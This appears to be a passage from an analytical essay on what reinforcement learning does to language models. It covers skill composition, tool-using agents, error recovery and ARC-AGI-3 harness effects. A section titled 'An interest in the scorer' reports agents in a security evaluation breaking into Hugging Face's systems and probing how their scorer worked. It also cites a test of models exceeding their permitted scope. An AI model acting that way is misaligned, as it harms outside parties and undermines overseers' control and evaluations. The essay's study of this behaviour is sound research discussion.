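The disagreement may depend partly on which tasks researchers choose. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which RL raised pass@128 above the base model's only when earlier training had left room for improvement on the task and the RL problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Standard maths and coding tests often don't meet the first condition because base models have seen so much similar material.

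*Select and Improve* (2026) tested whether RL could teach a model to chain calculations it could already do separately, using each result in the next. RL on problems with three to five parts improved the model substantially if it had seen two-part examples beforehand, but not at all otherwise. The paper notes that this conflicts with another study, in which RL did teach a model to combine skills it already had.

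*OMEGA* (2025) is closer to the negative result. Models trained by RL on two separate maths skills often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases failed when a problem required both. On problems that needed a different kind of strategy, their accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, had more success with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 make 22 as 3 × 5 + 7. After RL, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training and use arrangements of operations they hadn't trained on. They learned shallow, balanced arrangements before deeply nested ones, and some nested ones remained difficult.

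These experiments suggest that RL can extend combinations of known steps, though not reliably. They provide little evidence that it invents strategies. Extending combinations can still matter a great deal. For example, the Sokoban network builds a route across a whole board by repeating a rule about one square and its neighbours.

Researchers have also looked for new structure inside the models. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features whose measured link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in RL and clearly positive by the end. It presents them as reasoning behaviours that RL built from scratch. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concluded that RL changed the probabilities of models' outputs but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors. Both papers could be right, since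 they studied different features. The 13 features may also have been present from the start but too weak to detect.

### Models that can act and see the result

Yue and colleagues suggested that RL might achieve more if models interacted with an environment instead of submitting one answer. Such interaction would also close the inner loop.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a model a search tool and tested it with different numbers of attempts and searches. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so repeating the first search won't help.

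On 100 questions of this kind, with 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt, the base model solved 77 and the RL-trained model solved 81. Only one of the two models solved the question in six cases, and in five of them it was the RL-trained model. If each model were equally likely to be the one that succeeded, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence that RL expanded the model's abilities. The comparison with a model trained to imitate expert searches, which solved 73 questions, is stronger. Those two models differed on ten questions, and the RL-trained model solved nine of them.

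Zhai and colleagues attribute the improvement to a shift towards strategies the base model already used. With one attempt, the RL-trained model was slightly worse than the base model, at 33.5% compared with 36.3%.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) investigated where such gains come from. They limited how many turns a model could take and gave it eight attempts at each task. The table compares a 4-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO training on a grid game and on coding tasks.

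| Share of full turn limit | Grid game, base | Grid game, after RL | Coding, base | Coding, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30.3% | 28.7% | 34.0% | 29.2% |
| 50% | 49.1% | 55.1% | 43.5% | 48.0% |
| 75% | 58.7% | 68.1% | 47.3% | 56.0% |
| 100% | 61.6% | 72.4% | 48.3% | 59.0% |

Zhu and colleagues then put both models in identical situations and compared their next actions. The RL-trained model chose better in only 42.8% of situations in the grid game and 46.8% in coding. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the comparison, these figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. The RL-trained model was also more likely to finish the task from there. In the grid game, it did so 51.3% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the other model.

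RL had therefore mainly made the model better at recovering from errors, and recovery takes time. The closed-loop cruise control had a similar tradeoff, as it was slightly less accurate on the flat but did far better on hills. This result is good evidence for the control view of language models that act over many turns, whether or not their individual actions are new.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

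ARC-AGI-3 tests models in small turn-based games without telling them the rules or the goal, so they have to experiment to find out what their actions do. The ARC Prize foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. The April revision of its paper gives 0.50% as the best score for a leading model at release. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

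A harness is the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and controls what it can read about earlier turns. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long game may not fit. With the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to keep. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations.

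| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled Sol's score.

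The comparison between March and September used more similar conditions, so better harnesses alone don't explain the difference in scores. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because newer models differ in many ways and ARC Prize didn't compare Astra with its own base model. The scores are better evidence of runtime adaptation, because Astra isn't given the rules and has to work them out from what it observes during a game.

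With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. It kept notes on objects, rules and sequences of planned moves in a compact shorthand. But the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

### An interest in the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were language models running repeatedly with access to tools. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR judged that the agents seemed mainly motivated by a wish to understand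 how the evaluation's scorer worked.

This doesn't by itself show that RL makes models pursue reward, because a score in an evaluation isn't a reward in the RL sense. If no training is taking place, a high score doesn't change the network. The agents' interest in the scorer must have come from earlier training, their instructions, or both.

Training on checkable tasks could produce such an interest. A program's output determines the reward in every episode, so finding out what the program checks will often increase the reward. Turner's argument that training strengthens whatever accompanies reward would apply to learning about scorers as much as to putting away trash. But a system that only wanted to complete its assigned task would also have reason to learn how the evaluation defined success, as a student might read a marking scheme before an exam. We therefore can't tell from the finding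 whether the agents valued the score for its own sake.

In an experiment like the one with the rats and the food pellets, researchers could tell a model that the score no longer matters and see whether it still investigates the scorer when doing so doesn't help with the task. If it did, this would suggest that it investigates the scorer because training instilled a habit or goal, rather than as a means to finish the task.

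The evidence about motives is also limited. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. According to The Decoder, METR's wider proposals for investigating such incidents include asking whether particular RL training runs reinforced the behaviour. The connection with RL is plausible but unproven until someone traces the behaviour to a training run.

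OpenAI later built a test of whether models go beyond their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases, and Astra in 0%. This is the company's own result on one test, and good behaviour there doesn't show what goal a model has or how it would behave elsewhere.

### The network or the whole system?

The agents in the July incident worked for several days, over many calls to the network. Anything the system learned in that time had to be kept in its context, notes or other storage. So it matters whether "the policy" means the frozen network alone or the network together with its memory, its tools and the loop that keeps calling it.

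The choice matters even for the heated room. An engineer who tested the controller with integral action but left out its running total would wrongly conclude that it couldn't remove a steady error. Someone who tests a language model without its notes could make the same mistake.

Tools can also move the planning outside the network. ARC Prize tried Astra in another harness, called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote programs to find routes and predict the guards' movements, and another to check the predictions against what happened. A system that chooses its moves with such programs is planning by Turner's standard, even if the network has no internal search procedure. ARC Prize attributes the results with this harness to the model and its tools together.

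Researchers who want to know whether training produced a planner in the parameters should study the network alone. If they want to predict what a deployed product will do, they should also include everything that carries information from one action to the next. They could then apply Kenton and colleagues' test to each version by reversing the controls during a game and checking whether the system changes its play, with and without its notes.

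The harness also affects what RL teaches the network. Zhu and colleagues' model did worse than its base model when it had only a quarter of the turns allowed in training. They then trained another copy with varying limits and told it how many turns remained. With a quarter of the turns, this copy scored 37.6% on the grid game, against 28.7% for the model trained at the full limit. It also did slightly better with all the turns.
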